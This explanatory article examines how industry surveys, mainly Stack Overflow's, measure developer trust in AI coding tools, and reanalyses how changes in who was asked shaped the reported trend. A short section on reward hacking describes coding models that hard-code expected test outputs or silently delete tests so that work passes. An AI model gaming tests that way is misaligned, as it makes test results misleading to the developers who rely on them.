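# Developer trust in AI coding tools as measured by industry surveys

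## Who asks developers about trust in AI tools, and what do they ask?

AI coding tools use large language models to write, complete, explain or repair code. Early ones mostly finished the line or function a developer was typing. Many now work as coding agents, which carry out several steps on their own, such as editing files and running tests, before a person looks at the result. Since 2023 a few organisations have regularly asked software developers whether they use these tools, like them and trust their output. The best-known result comes from a Stack Overflow press release, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), which reported that 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. How much that rise means depends on who answered and exactly what they were asked.

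### Four survey programmes

Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer website for programmers. It ran its first survey in 2011, according to *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (Stack Overflow, 2026), and has asked about AI tools since 2023. The method notes for the 2025 survey, in *How do you feel about the length of the survey this year?* (Stack Overflow, 2025), list the main sources of respondents as messages on the site, blog posts, newsletters, banner ads and social media. Reddit ads supplied less than 2%. Stack Overflow adds that highly engaged users were more likely to notice the invitations. Consistent with this, 76% in the results on the site's own community had used it for six years or more (Stack Overflow, 2025).

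Pollsters often correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which means counting answers from under-represented groups more and answers from over-represented groups less. Stack Overflow does not say that it weights its results. It publishes individual answers going back to 2011 as files that anyone can download (Stack Overflow, 2025), so outsiders can try to reweight them.

DORA, short for DevOps Research and Assessment, studies how organisations build and release software. It has belonged to Google Cloud since 2018. Its 2024 report measured AI's effect on software delivery, and its next, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), focused almost entirely on AI. The 2025 report draws on answers from 4,867 people, collected in June and July of that year. DORA invited them through blogs, email and social media, and asked people in the field to pass the invitation on. It then used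 a panel (people who have signed up to take surveys) to reach industries and groups that such invitations tend to miss. Not all the respondents were developers. Engineering managers were among the three largest groups, and project managers and senior executives also answered. DORA doesn't describe any weighting of the plain percentages, though its statisticians adjust for things like experience when they estimate how AI use relates to other outcomes. DORA publishes its questions but, as it explains in its answers to readers, withholds the raw responses to protect privacy.

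JetBrains, which makes code editors and other programming tools, takes the most care over its sample. Its survey has covered AI tools since 2023, and the 2025 edition included 24,534 developers. JetBrains' *Methodology* (2025) describes how the company recruits respondents through its own channels and through adverts on outside sites such as Facebook, Reddit and Zhihu. It uses the outside respondents as its baseline because fewer of them are its customers. It weights them so that each region counts in proportion to its estimated number of professional developers, and then fixes the share of students and the unemployed at 17% in every country. It then adds the respondents from its own channels by solving a system of more than 30 linear equations and inequalities. The solution gives each respondent a weight and keeps the shares of programming languages and of JetBrains users at their levels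 in the outside sample. Of the many sets of weights that would satisfy the system, JetBrains picks the one in which the weights vary least, which is sensible because a few respondents with enormous weights would make the results unstable.

The weights still depend on the accuracy of the estimates behind them, and JetBrains admits that the 17% is the only figure it has. In 2025 it also multiplied the share of its own users by 0.9 because it suspected they were more willing to finish a half-hour questionnaire. JetBrains' *Methodology* (2023) has the same three stages without this reduction, so even the most careful of the four programmes did not treat its answers in quite the same way every year. JetBrains releases its raw data, and had already done so for the 29,269 answers behind its *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2022* (2023).

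GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, hired the polling firm Wakefield Research, which questioned 500 developers in the United States for the results presented in Shani's *Survey reveals AI's impact on the developer experience* (2023). The survey excluded students and managers and covered only companies with more than 1,000 staff (Ramel, 2023). The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, in *An explosion in software engineers using AI coding tools?*, had to ask GitHub for more details about the sample because the company had not published them. In 2024 the survey grew to 2,000 people, 500 each from the United States, Brazil, Germany and India, according to Neowin's *GitHub reveals AI use growing among software developers with stark regional differences*. GitHub asked them whether they had ever used AI coding tools, and deliberately not how often, as its chief operating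 officer, Kyle Daigle, noted in *Survey*. Recruiting through a polling firm avoids a sample skewed toward a website's regular visitors, but the equal quotas give Germany the same weight as India in any pooled figure, and the 2023 survey left out everyone at small firms. GitHub has published its results as blog posts and short leaflets, with much less about method than the other three provide.

All four sponsors have a commercial interest in how developers feel about AI. Stack Overflow sells companies a private version of its site for sharing knowledge among staff, and it licenses its archive of human-written answers to firms that build AI models. Distrust of AI output suits that business. In the 2025 press release, its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, cited the growing lack of trust and, within a few sentences, promoted the company's "trusted human intelligence layer". Google, GitHub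 and JetBrains sell AI tools and benefit if developers feel at ease with them. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) carries an advert for Google's Gemini Enterprise. GitHub's *2024 Developer Survey India* (2024) promotes GitHub's own AI-powered tools, and JetBrains has addressed a report on developer productivity, drawn from its surveys, to "enterprise customers in particular". DORA's 2025 report also had corporate sponsors, and one of its authors advises GitHub's chief executive.

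None of this makes the percentages wrong, but it shows more in how the publishers describe them. Stack Overflow announced an all-time low in trust, while DORA described developers' doubts about AI output as healthy scepticism and "a sign of mature adoption". The raw files from Stack Overflow and JetBrains offer some protection, because readers who question a headline can count the responses themselves.

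### A shrinking, self-selected audience

Stack Overflow's respondents see a banner or an email and decide whether to fill in a long questionnaire, rather than being chosen at random. Statisticians call this self-selection, and it biases the results when the decision to take part is related to the answers. People with strong feelings about AI, for or against, may well be more likely to respond to a survey about it. The survey software also blocks developers in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Crimea.

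A large sample does not solve this problem. Stack Overflow (2026) counted 14,304 answers to its question on trust. In a random sample of that size, chance would normally move a percentage by less than one point either way, compared with a little over four points in a random sample of 500. But these margins account only for chance. If the people who respond are not representative of developers, more responses narrow the margin but leave that error in place.

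The number of people answering the Stack Overflow survey has also fallen by roughly two thirds in three years, from about 90,000 in 2023 to 65,437 in 2024, 49,009 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. (The 2025 figure excludes some 15,000 responses that Stack Overflow did not use.) Those who stopped answering may differ from those who still do. A developer who now puts every question to a chatbot has little reason to visit Stack Overflow, and so never sees the survey banner. If such developers trust AI more than most, their absence lowers the measured trust. This is a plausible guess, but the loss of other respondents could have the opposite effect.

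A change in the mix of respondents' countries can shift a survey's overall trust figure considerably. In the 2025 survey, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools highly or somewhat, compared with 22% in Germany. Suppose a survey covered only these two countries, with half its respondents from each. Overall trust would be 39%. If four in five respondents the next year were German, and trust within each country stayed the same, overall trust would fall ten points to 29%.

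Stack Overflow's respondents seem to have changed in other ways. The share who freelance or work for themselves rose from 3.9% to 10.5% between the 2025 and 2026 surveys. Stack Overflow took this to mean that technologists are leaving employment, but a near-tripling in one year could as easily mean that a different mix of people responded. DORA has been more open about this kind of uncertainty. When its 2022 results differed from those of earlier years, it told readers that some of the shifts might come from sampling and analysis, and that it could not know which.

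### Trust, favourability and reliance

From 2023 to 2025, Stack Overflow asked respondents how much they trusted the accuracy of AI tools' output, meaning how far they said they believed it was correct. A separate question measured favourability, or how positive they were about using AI tools at work. A developer may enjoy using a tool that makes mistakes if the mistakes are easy to fix. In 2024, 72% were favourable, while 31% distrusted the accuracy of the output (Stack Overflow, 2024).

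DORA's question is similar to Stack Overflow's but not identical. DORA's 2025 *Survey Questions* asks people to rate how much they trusted the quality of AI output at work over the last three months, on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "a great deal". Quality covers more than accuracy, since code can give the right result and still be hard to maintain. The lowest option on DORA's scale is an absence of trust, whereas Stack Overflow offered options for active distrust. Percentages from the two surveys therefore measure different things.

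Reliance is what developers do with AI output, such as accepting it unread, whether or not they say they trust it. A driver in a strange town may rely completely on a satnav they think is unreliable, because they have no map and no time to stop. DORA asks about reliance separately from trust, though the answers are still self-reported. It then combines the answers on trust, on reliance and on how readily people turn to AI for a task into a single score for "AI adoption". This may be statistically sound, since the three tend to go together, but the combined score hides the people who use the tools heavily and believe little of what they get.

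Opinion surveys alone cannot measure calibration, which is how closely developers' trust matches a tool's true reliability. That also requires measuring how often the tool is right. Without that measurement, a fall in trust could be good or bad. Developers who had trusted a tool too much, for example, would be better calibrated after becoming more suspicious.

A few survey terms help in interpreting the percentages. The base of a question is the group of respondents whose answers make up its percentages. It is often far smaller than the headline total. Stack Overflow's 2026 survey had 30,903 participants, and fewer than half of them answered the question on trust. In JetBrains' report on developer productivity, the number of answers per question ran from 146 to 6,144. A current user is a respondent who says they use AI tools now, rather than planning or refusing to. If only current users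 are asked about trust, the results leave out people who avoid the tools because they distrust them, so trust will look higher. A select-all question lets respondents tick every option that applies, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. The shares also depend on whether people or ticks are counted. If 100 people tick 300 boxes and 60 of those ticks go to one option, that option has 60% of the people but 20% of the ticks. In 2025 Stack Overflow switched some of its questions from counting ticks to counting people.

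Academic researchers rarely define "trust" either. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 2,670 papers published in leading software engineering conferences and journals from 2022 to 2024. Of these, 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of the 58 defined it, and one drew on an established model of trust from another discipline. The review might have missed implicit definitions, but the gap is hard to dismiss because it also found that such models are commonly used in neighbouring fields.

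Baltes and colleagues mainly criticise studies that treat acceptance as trust. These studies, including work with co-authors at Microsoft, Google and Amazon, took the share of AI suggestions that developers accept as a sign of how much they trust the tool. Psychologists and philosophers hold that trust is an attitude, not a behaviour. The definition that Baltes and colleagues cite most, from Mayer and co-authors in 1995, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions in the expectation that the party will do something important to you. A developer may accept a suggestion without that willingness, because of a deadline or because the task hardly matters.

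The industry surveys avoid that mistake because they ask about the attitude directly. But Baltes and colleagues also object that a questionnaire cannot capture the moment when someone makes themselves vulnerable. Ticking "somewhat trust" carries none of the risk, possibly serious, of putting unread code into a payment system. A single question also leaves out the setting, though people may trust a tool for one task and not for another. In Mayer and co-authors' model, trust rests on the other party's ability, goodwill and integrity, and a question about accuracy covers only ability.

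### Reward hacking and test gaming

Code written by an AI tool can pass its tests and still be wrong, which is a particular problem for trust. Companies train coding models partly by setting them programming tasks, running automatic tests on the answers and reinforcing whatever passes. Reward hacking is when a model earns a good score in a way its designers did not intend, without doing the task. In code, this is often test gaming, or making the tests pass without making the program correct. For example, if the tests for a function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit check only that 0 gives 32 and 100 gives 212, a function that contains those two answers and returns zero for everything else will pass, even though it converts a body temperature of 37 degrees to zero.

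An ordinary bug has a fair chance of failing a test and alerting the developer, but test gaming makes the test result itself misleading. This matters because many developers trust their tests and code reviews to catch the AI's errors more than they trust the AI itself, a substitution that Baltes and colleagues call "trust laundering". Test gaming can also be simpler than writing a fake function. In the foreword to DORA's 2025 report, the software author Gene Kim, an enthusiast for these tools, lists "silently deleted tests" among the problems met in using them.

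## Did developers' trust fall between 2023 and 2025?

The published figures show a clear fall in trust. In 2023, 42% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI output, and 43% did in 2024. By 2025 the share had dropped to 33%, according to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025). Distrust rose from 27% to 46% over the same period, mostly in the final year. But the company asked a different group of people each time. In 2025 it began asking developers who don't use AI tools, and they gave about a fifth of the answers. Trust probably also fell among developers who use the tools, though by well under ten points.

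### Three years of answers

Stack Overflow worded the trust question identically in 2024 and 2025, asking about AI output "as part of your development workflow" and offering five answers, from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". The table below combines the 2025 results with those in Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024). The 2023 figures come from Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023), except the neutral and total distrust shares, which come from Wright (2023), in *Developers*.

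| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly trust | 3% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Somewhat trust | 39% | 40.3% | 29.6% |
| Neither trust nor distrust | 31% | 26.6% | 21.6% |
| Somewhat distrust | 21% | 22.5% | 26.1% |
| Highly distrust | 6% | 7.9% | 19.6% |
| Total trust | 42% | 43.0% | 32.7% |
| Total distrust | 27% | 30.4% | 45.7% |
| Favourable to using AI tools (separate question) | 77% | 71.9% | 59.7% |

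Two of these entries were calculated by subtraction. The 21% for 2023 is total distrust minus the 6% who highly distrusted. Stack Overflow omitted the neutral share from its published 2025 results, so the figure here is 100% minus the other four answers, which add up to 78.4%.

A few of Stack Overflow's own numbers differ from those in the table. The company usually gives distrust in 2024 as 31%, apparently because it rounded 22.5 and 7.9 up before adding them. The headline of its *Annual Developer Survey Finds 77% of Developers Favorable of AI Tools* (2023) puts trust at 48%, but the text underneath gives 42%, which is the sum of the separate answers.

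Most of the change in 2025 was in strong distrust. "Highly distrust" rose from 7.9% to 19.6%, almost 12 of the 15 points by which total distrust rose. "Highly trust" rose slightly. If the same sort of people had gradually become disappointed, more of them would probably have moved one step down the scale, such as from trusting somewhat to being neutral, and the neutral share would not have shrunk. The increase in strong distrust looks more like the result of the company surveying people it had not asked before.

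Stack Overflow collected the 2025 answers between May 29 and June 23 of that year, as ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) notes. Only 31% of respondents used AI agents at work at the time, so most were judging chatbots and code completion.

### Where "40% to 29%" comes from

The better-known figures for this fall come from Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which was published the same day as the survey results and reported that trust had dropped "from 40% in previous years to just 29% this year". These figures appear to include only the people who chose "somewhat trust", 40.3% in 2024 and 29.6% in 2025, with the decimals cut off instead of rounded. The company does not explain the calculation, but nothing else in the two sets of results fits as well.

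Leaving out the small group who highly trust AI makes trust look about three points lower in both years. It hardly affects the size of the fall, which is 10.7 points without them and 10.3 with them. Stack Overflow's *What the AI trust gap means for enterprise SaaS* (2026) mixes the two counts in one paragraph, giving the share of developers who trust AI in 2025 first as 29% and then as 33%. A reader who took 43% for 2024 from one article and 29% for 2025 from another would overstate the fall as 14 points.

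Both versions are still in use. In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, the company's chief executive described a fall from about 40% to about 30%. In July 2025, the news site Tech.co reported a fall from 43% to 33%.

### A different group each year

The number of people who answered each question gives away who was asked. In 2024, 60,907 people told Stack Overflow whether they used AI tools, and 61.8% said they did, which makes about 37,640 current users. The trust question drew 37,302 answers. The two numbers also match within each type of respondent:

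| 2024 respondents | Current users (calculated) | Answers on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Professional developers | 29,103 | 28,829 |
| People learning to code | 4,272 | 4,215 |
| Other coders | 4,305 | 4,258 |

The survey software probably showed the trust question only to people who had just said they used AI. This is an inference from three matches among the published counts, which would be hard to explain otherwise. The 2024 questionnaire would be better evidence.

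In 2025, the number of answers to the trust question no longer matched the number of current users. Of the 33,662 people who answered the usage question, 78.5% (roughly 26,400) currently used AI tools, 5.3% planned to start soon, and 16.2% had no such plans. Stack Overflow counted 33,244 answers to the trust question, about 6,800 more than there were current users. The extra answers must have come from people who had not said they used AI tools. Almost everyone who reached the AI questions seems to have answered the one on trust.

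The 2023 base was different again. In that year's article, Stack Overflow gives the trust shares for "those using or planning to use AI tools". They made up 70% of respondents in Stack Overflow's *2023 Developer Survey* (2023), with 44% using AI already and 26% planning to. The individual answers are consistent with this. Baselight's *Stack Overflow 2023 Survey Dataset* is a copy of them, and the first people in it who answered "No, and I don't plan to" have blanks for trust and favourability. (Anyone who wants to check further should know that in this copy the trust answers sit under the column heading AIBen, and the answers about benefits under AIAcc.)

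So the base was users and planners in 2023, users alone in 2024, and practically everyone in 2025. No two years are directly comparable.

The neutral share missing from the 2025 results (21.6%) is almost equal to the share of respondents who did not use AI (21.5%), but the breakdown by type of respondent shows that they are not the same group. Among people learning to code, 26.7% did not use AI, but only 18.7% are missing from the trust answers. Among professional developers, 19.3% did not use AI and 21.7% are missing. In a copy of the 2025 answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and AI models, the first two respondents both used AI tools and answered "Neither trust nor distrust".

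Stack Overflow's survey already had a neutral option before 2025. The company's 2024 results put 26.6% in that category, and Wright reported 31% on the fence in 2023. Yet according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the 2025 survey introduced a neutral option "that redistributed responses". The real change was in who answered, which the retrospective overlooks despite comparing 2024 with 2025 at length.

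### How much of the fall the new base could explain

Overall trust in 2025 is an average of two groups, weighted by their size. If U is the percentage of users who trust AI and N the percentage of non-users who do, then

32.7 = 0.785 × U + 0.215 × N

The published results do not include N, and the estimate of U depends heavily on it. If no non-users trusted AI, all the trust came from users, and U is 32.7 divided by 0.785, or 41.7%. That is only 1.3 points below the 43.0% of 2024. If 10% of non-users trusted AI, they contributed 2.15 points to the total and users contributed the other 30.55, which makes U 38.9%. If non-users trusted AI exactly as often as users did, U is 32.7% and the whole fall is real.

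The same calculation applies to distrust. If every non-user distrusted AI, non-users would account for 21.5 of the 45.7 percentage points, leaving 24.2 from users. Since users made up 78.5% of respondents, distrust among them would be 30.8%, compared with 30.4% in 2024.

| Assumption about non-users in 2025 | Users who trust | Users who distrust |
|---|---|---|
| None trust, all distrust | 41.7% | 30.8% |
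| 10% trust, 80% distrust | 38.9% | 36.3% |
| 20% trust, 60% distrust | 36.2% | 41.8% |
| Same answers as users | 32.7% | 45.7% |
| For comparison, users in 2024 | 43.0% | 30.4% |

The first row shows that if all the non-users distrusted AI, users in 2025 would have had almost the same level of trust as users in 2024, and the ten-point drop would have come almost entirely from adding non-users.

That row is too extreme to be true, because it requires every non-user to have distrusted the output. A quarter of the non-users planned to adopt AI tools soon, and others may have stayed away because their employer forbids the tools. Some presumably had no opinion, since the question is about output in "your development workflow" and they had no AI output in theirs. A more believable best case is that the planners answered like users and that everyone who had ruled out AI distrusted it. In that case,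 39.0% of users trusted the output and 35.2% distrusted it, so opinion still worsened by four or five points.

The bottom of the table is no more believable, because it requires people who avoid AI tools to trust them as much as people who use them. The limited evidence suggests that non-users trust them less. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) surveyed 237 people, 65 of whom did not use coding agents, and found that trust rose with use, with a correlation of 0.58 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Its trust score combined four attitudes, including whether AI coding tools are overhyped, so it is broader than trust in accuracy. The survey does not establish whether using the tools builds trust or trusting people use them more, but non-users would be less trusting in either case.

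Trust among users therefore probably fell by between one and seven points, the range between the first and third rows of the table, and about four is a reasonable guess. A modest shift in respondents' countries could by itself cause the smallest fall in the table, 1.3 points. The share of all participants who answered the AI usage question also dropped from 93% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, and nobody outside the company can say how those who dropped out felt about AI.

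### Experience, or non-use?

The change of base also casts doubt on Stack Overflow's finding that experienced developers are the most cautious. The raw percentages support it, but experienced developers are also less likely to use AI than other working developers. The last column below gives trust among users on the extreme assumption that no non-user trusts AI.

| 2025 respondents | Use AI | Trust | Distrust | Trust among users, if no non-user trusts |
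|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 years' work experience | 85.1% | 34.1% | 43.2% | 40.1% |
| 5–10 years | 83.1% | 33.1% | 45.8% | 39.8% |
| More than 10 years | 77.5% | 31.1% | 47.4% | 40.1% |
| Learning to code | 73.3% | 37.4% | 43.9% | 51.0% |

The gap between new and experienced developers was only three points, and it disappears on this assumption. If 10% of the non-users in each group trusted AI, a gap of about one point would remain. So experienced developers who use AI may trust it about as much as new developers who use it, but a smaller share of experienced developers use it.

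Learners have the most non-users of the four groups and still trust AI the most, so whether people use AI can't be the only thing that affects trust. In its retrospective, Stack Overflow reported that trust among learners fell from 49.1% to 37.4% and took this as a sign of a more discerning audience. But if no non-user trusted AI, trust among learners who used it was 51.0%, slightly higher than the year before, so the published percentages can't establish that trust fell among learners who used AI.

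### Trust can fall without anyone losing it

Even if trust among users did drop from 43% to about 39%, that would not show that individual developers came to trust their tools less, because the users of 2025 were partly different people. The share of respondents who used AI rose from 62% to 79% in a year. Late adopters may well be more sceptical than early enthusiasts, and some may be using AI only because their employer wants them to.

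People who would have counted as users in 2024 make up 79% of users in 2025, and newcomers make up the other 21%. If, for example, 43% of the first group still trust AI but only 25% of newcomers do, the share of all users who trust it falls to 39.2%, although nobody has changed their mind.

The way the company asked about use may have added to the number of newcomers. In 2024 respondents could only answer "yes", "no", or "no, but soon". In 2025 the "yes" option was split by how often people used the tools, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), and 13.7% chose "monthly or infrequently". Some of them might have answered "no" to the older question. Counting only daily and weekly users gives 64.8%, close to the 61.8% of 2024. Use may still have grown, but some of the new users counted in 2025 may have used AI very little.

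In its 2026 article on business software, Stack Overflow finds it strange that adoption and trust are "moving in diametrically opposed directions", since people usually trust a technology more as they use it. Part of what the company calls the trust gap comes from who is counted. Including people who reject AI lowers the trust figure, and an influx of reluctant users can lower it too, even while the number of people using the tools grows.

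By the same reasoning, trust among users may have begun to fall between 2023 and 2024, before the decline that made headlines. The reported figure barely changed, from 42% to 43%, but the 2023 figure included planners, who were more than a third of those counted, and the 2024 figure did not. If planners trusted AI half as often as users did, trust among users was about 52% in 2023 and fell nine points by 2024. If they trusted it just as often, there was no fall. Half is an arbitrary choice, but people who have not tried a tool do tend to reserve judgement, and the neutral share fell from 31% to 27% when planners were no longer counted.

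### Favourability barely moved in 2025

Favourability also appears to have fallen, from 77% in 2023 to 72% in 2024 and 60% in 2025, but the group asked about it changed too, in a different way from the group asked about trust. In 2024, Stack Overflow received 45,873 answers to this question. Users and planners together came to about 46,050 people, so both groups seem to have been asked. This match, like the one for trust, holds separately for professionals, learners and other coders. In 2025 there were 33,412 answers, which is again nearly everyone.

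The people added in 2025 were therefore the 16.2% who neither used AI nor planned to. The question was how favourable they were to using AI tools in their own work, so it is safe to assume that few of them answered favourably. If none did, the 59.7% who answered favourably all came from the 83.8% who used AI or planned to, and 71.2% of that group was favourable, compared with 71.9% in 2024. If one in ten of the added people answered favourably, the 2025 figure for that group is 69.3%. On these assumptions, the twelve-point drop that the company reported shrinks to about one to three points.

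The rise in "very unfavorable" answers supports this reading. They made up 1.2% of answers in 2024 (about 550 people) and 9.6% in 2025 (about 3,200 people), even though far fewer people took the survey in 2025. Opinions rarely worsen that abruptly, but adding roughly 5,450 people who had ruled out AI would produce this effect.

Learners are again the exception, this time in the other direction. Their favourability fell from 72.2% to 52.8%. Even if every favourable learner used AI or planned to, favourability within that group was only 65.6%, so it fell by at least six or seven points. The equivalent figure for professional developers is 71.7%, almost unchanged from 72.0% in 2024.

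The smaller fall from 77% in 2023 to 72% in 2024 got much less attention but is better supported. Blanks in the individual answers suggest that the 2023 survey skipped people with no plans to use AI, as the 2024 survey evidently did, although Stack Overflow's 2023 article introduces the 77% with the words "Regardless of current use", as if everyone had answered. If so, both figures cover only people who used AI or planned to, and the five-point decline can't come from adding people who had no such plans. The mix of these two groups did change, as many who had planned to use AI became users. Stack Overflow thought at the time that "disappointing results from usage" could be the reason for the decline, which is plausible, but the survey offers no direct evidence for it.

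### A second check: complex tasks

In 2024 and 2025, Stack Overflow also asked how well AI tools handle complex tasks. This question is about ability rather than accuracy, but the group answering it changed in the same way. The 37,021 answers in 2024 roughly match the number of AI users, and the 33,230 in 2025 roughly match the number of users and non-users combined. If developers' view of the tools had collapsed, these answers should also have become much more negative.

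At first glance it is. In 2024, 34.4% of professional developers rated AI as good or very good at complex tasks, and in 2025 only 29.1% did. But in 2025 the company added a sixth answer for people who didn't use AI for complex tasks or didn't know, and 15.3% of professionals chose it. Nobody could choose it in 2024. The fair comparison leaves these people out and recalculates the other shares from the 84.7% who gave a rating:

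| Professional developers who gave a rating | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Very well | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Good, but not great | 31.5% | 29.8% |
| Neither good nor bad | 20.9% | 16.8% |
| Bad | 32.3% | 26.9% |
| Very poor | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Total good | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Total bad | 44.8% | 48.9% |

Positive ratings did not fall. Negative ratings rose by four points and neutral ones fell by the same amount, perhaps because people with no opinion had picked the neutral answer in 2024 for lack of a better option. As with trust, strong criticism grew most. "Very poor" ratings rose by nearly ten points, while the milder "bad" ratings fell by five.

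Some of those harsh ratings must have come from people who don't use the tools. Non-users made up 19.3% of professionals in 2025 and only 15.3% of professionals chose the new answer, so even if everyone who chose it was a non-user, at least 4% of professionals rated tools they didn't use. Many who chose it were probably users who didn't use AI for difficult work, in which case even more non-users gave ratings. If non-users making up about 6% of professionals rated AI as bad, they would account for the entire increase in bad ratings. The ratings are therefore little evidence that users thought less of AI's abilities than a year earlier.

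Stack Overflow reversed this result in its commentary on the 2025 survey. It wrote that 35% of professionals in 2024 believed AI tools struggled with complex tasks, and that the number had "dropped to 29%". Those are the shares who rated the tools as good at complex tasks. In its 2024 commentary, the company correctly reported that 45% of professionals thought AI tools were bad or very bad at them. Readers who rely on the 2025 commentary will believe that doubts about AI were fading, although the survey is well known for showing that they grew.

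This check is limited because a developer may think that AI is as good as ever at hard problems and still trust its output less, for instance after missing a subtle mistake in its answer to an easy one. Stack Overflow blamed the fall in trust on answers that are "almost right, but not quite". But it first asked about such frustrations in 2025, so it had no earlier figure to show that they had increased.

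### What the individual answers could settle

Stack Overflow's public file of 2025 answers should make this guesswork about non-users unnecessary. Its AISelect column records whether and how often a person uses AI tools, and its AIAcc column records how far they trust the output. Counting the AIAcc answers separately for each AISelect answer would give trust among users directly, and replace the range of one to seven points with a single number. Our World in Data already uses individual answers from Stack Overflow's files to calculate the share of professional developers who use AI.

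Stack Overflow did not break down trust by AI use in its 2025 results, although it did report AI users separately for the question on agents. The discussion of AI in its October 2026 retrospective does not include this breakdown either. Until someone publishes it, "trust fell from 43% to 33%" is accurate only as a comparison of two different groups of people.

The count would also show whether daily users trusted AI more than occasional users in 2025, but not whether they had lost less trust since 2024, because the 2024 survey did not ask how often people used AI. It also could not distinguish long-standing users who had become disillusioned from sceptics who had just started using AI. That would require following the same developers from year to year, but Stack Overflow publishes its survey answers without identifying respondents.

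## What did Stack Overflow find when it changed the question in 2026?

In 2026, Stack Overflow replaced its five-step trust scale with a list of conditions under which people might trust AI output, so the new answers can't be compared directly with earlier ones. It announced a huge rise in trust when it published the results on October 6. Almost half of respondents trusted AI output when they could easily check it, and only one in fifteen trusted it with important decisions.

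### Conditions instead of a scale

In 2026, Stack Overflow asked how much people trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their workflow. The new wording drops accuracy, adds agents and covers any kind of work, so the question no longer measures trust in accuracy as such. The 14,304 people who answered chose as follows:

| Answer in 2026 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 6,872 | 48.0% |
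| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 2,329 | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 2,326 | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 1,754 | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 949 | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 74 | 0.5% |

The counts add up to 14,304, so each person gave one answer, but many could have given two. A developer who uses AI only for low-risk work and also checks it fits both the first answer and the third. The first answer is about checking and most of the others are about what is at stake, so the answers don't form a single scale from less trust to more.

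"Easily verify" is also vague. Some people may have meant reading every line and others running the tests, which would not catch code written only to pass them.

### The 87% claim

On its results site, Stack Overflow says that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 87% combines the four answers that begin "I trust it", including the one limited to low-risk tasks.

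The 31% is wrong, because Stack Overflow gave total trust in 2025 as 33%. The company does not explain the lower number. It matches two other Stack Overflow figures, the share of developers who *distrusted* AI in 2024 and the share of the most experienced developers who trusted it in 2025, but either match could be a coincidence.

Correcting the 31% would hardly help, because the answer options in 2025 and 2026 are so different. Someone who checked AI's work because they thought it often made mistakes would probably have ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026 the same person could say they trusted AI when they could easily verify the output, and join the 87% without having changed their mind.

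If the older answers are counted just as generously, so that everyone except those who "highly distrust" AI has some trust in it, the total is 92% in 2024, 80% in 2025 and 87% in 2026. The 2026 figure is seven points higher than in 2025 but five points lower than in 2024. The comparison with 2024 is fairer because both years' answers seem to come from current users only. This count is still crude, since nobody knows which of the new answers a mildly distrustful person would have picked. The published results can't show whether trust rose or fell after 2025.

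In the public repository where it develops the questionnaire, Stack Overflow says that a substantially different question should get a new identifier so that older data can still be interpreted. It also invites people who suggest changing a recurring question to explain how the change would affect comparisons between years.

Stack Overflow also misdescribes the 48% on its results site, calling it the share who trust AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks", although low risk was a separate answer. Further down, it says AI's responses are not yet trustworthy enough to take at face value, which is hard to reconcile with a huge increase in trust.

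### High trust or low trust

The same answers can give almost any level of trust, depending on which of them count:

| Answers counted as trust | Total |
|---|---|
| Many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| The above, plus many tasks except important decisions | 22.9% |
| The above, plus output that is easy to verify | 71.0% |
| The above, plus low-risk tasks only | 87.2% |

Most of the difference comes from people who trust AI when they can check it. It's reasonable to count them as trusting AI, since people check the work of colleagues they trust, and few would bother to check output they expected to be worthless. But if trust means a willingness to be vulnerable, someone who checks everything has taken little risk. They may expect the tool to be wrong half the time and use it anyway, because its mistakes are easy to spot. So we can't tell much from their answer about how accurate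 they think AI is.

Writers have emphasized different parts of the results. A year after announcing an all-time low in trust, Stack Overflow led with the 87%. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), from the software training and consulting company Ardan Labs, opens by contrasting the 83% of respondents who use AI with the 6.6% who trust it with important decisions. Antipov (2026) also contrasts use with trust in *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся* (roughly, "Programmers are hooked on AI but still afraid to trust it"), published by the Russian security site SecurityLab, and argues that developers limit their trust to what they can verify.

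The tasks people give to AI fit that argument. According to Antipov, 69.3% use it to generate code in areas they know well, 63.8% to debug or restructure code, and 58.1% to write or improve tests. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Ardan Labs adds that about 75% find AI useful for implementation but only 35% for communication, and suggests that code is easier to judge because a developer can compile it and run tests. Other explanations are possible, since AI may be better at code and many employers may keep it away from live systems.

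Another question asked why people deliberately avoid AI at work or in their studies. Almost 59% gave a reason, and the most common, at 17.1%, was the fear of losing skills or training their own replacement. Someone who had taken the survey complained on a forum for the Elixir programming language that it did not let people say they avoided AI because of its quality. The list may therefore have left out one of the most obvious reasons for distrust, so the result does not show that these fears outweigh doubts about accuracy.

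### Who answered in 2026

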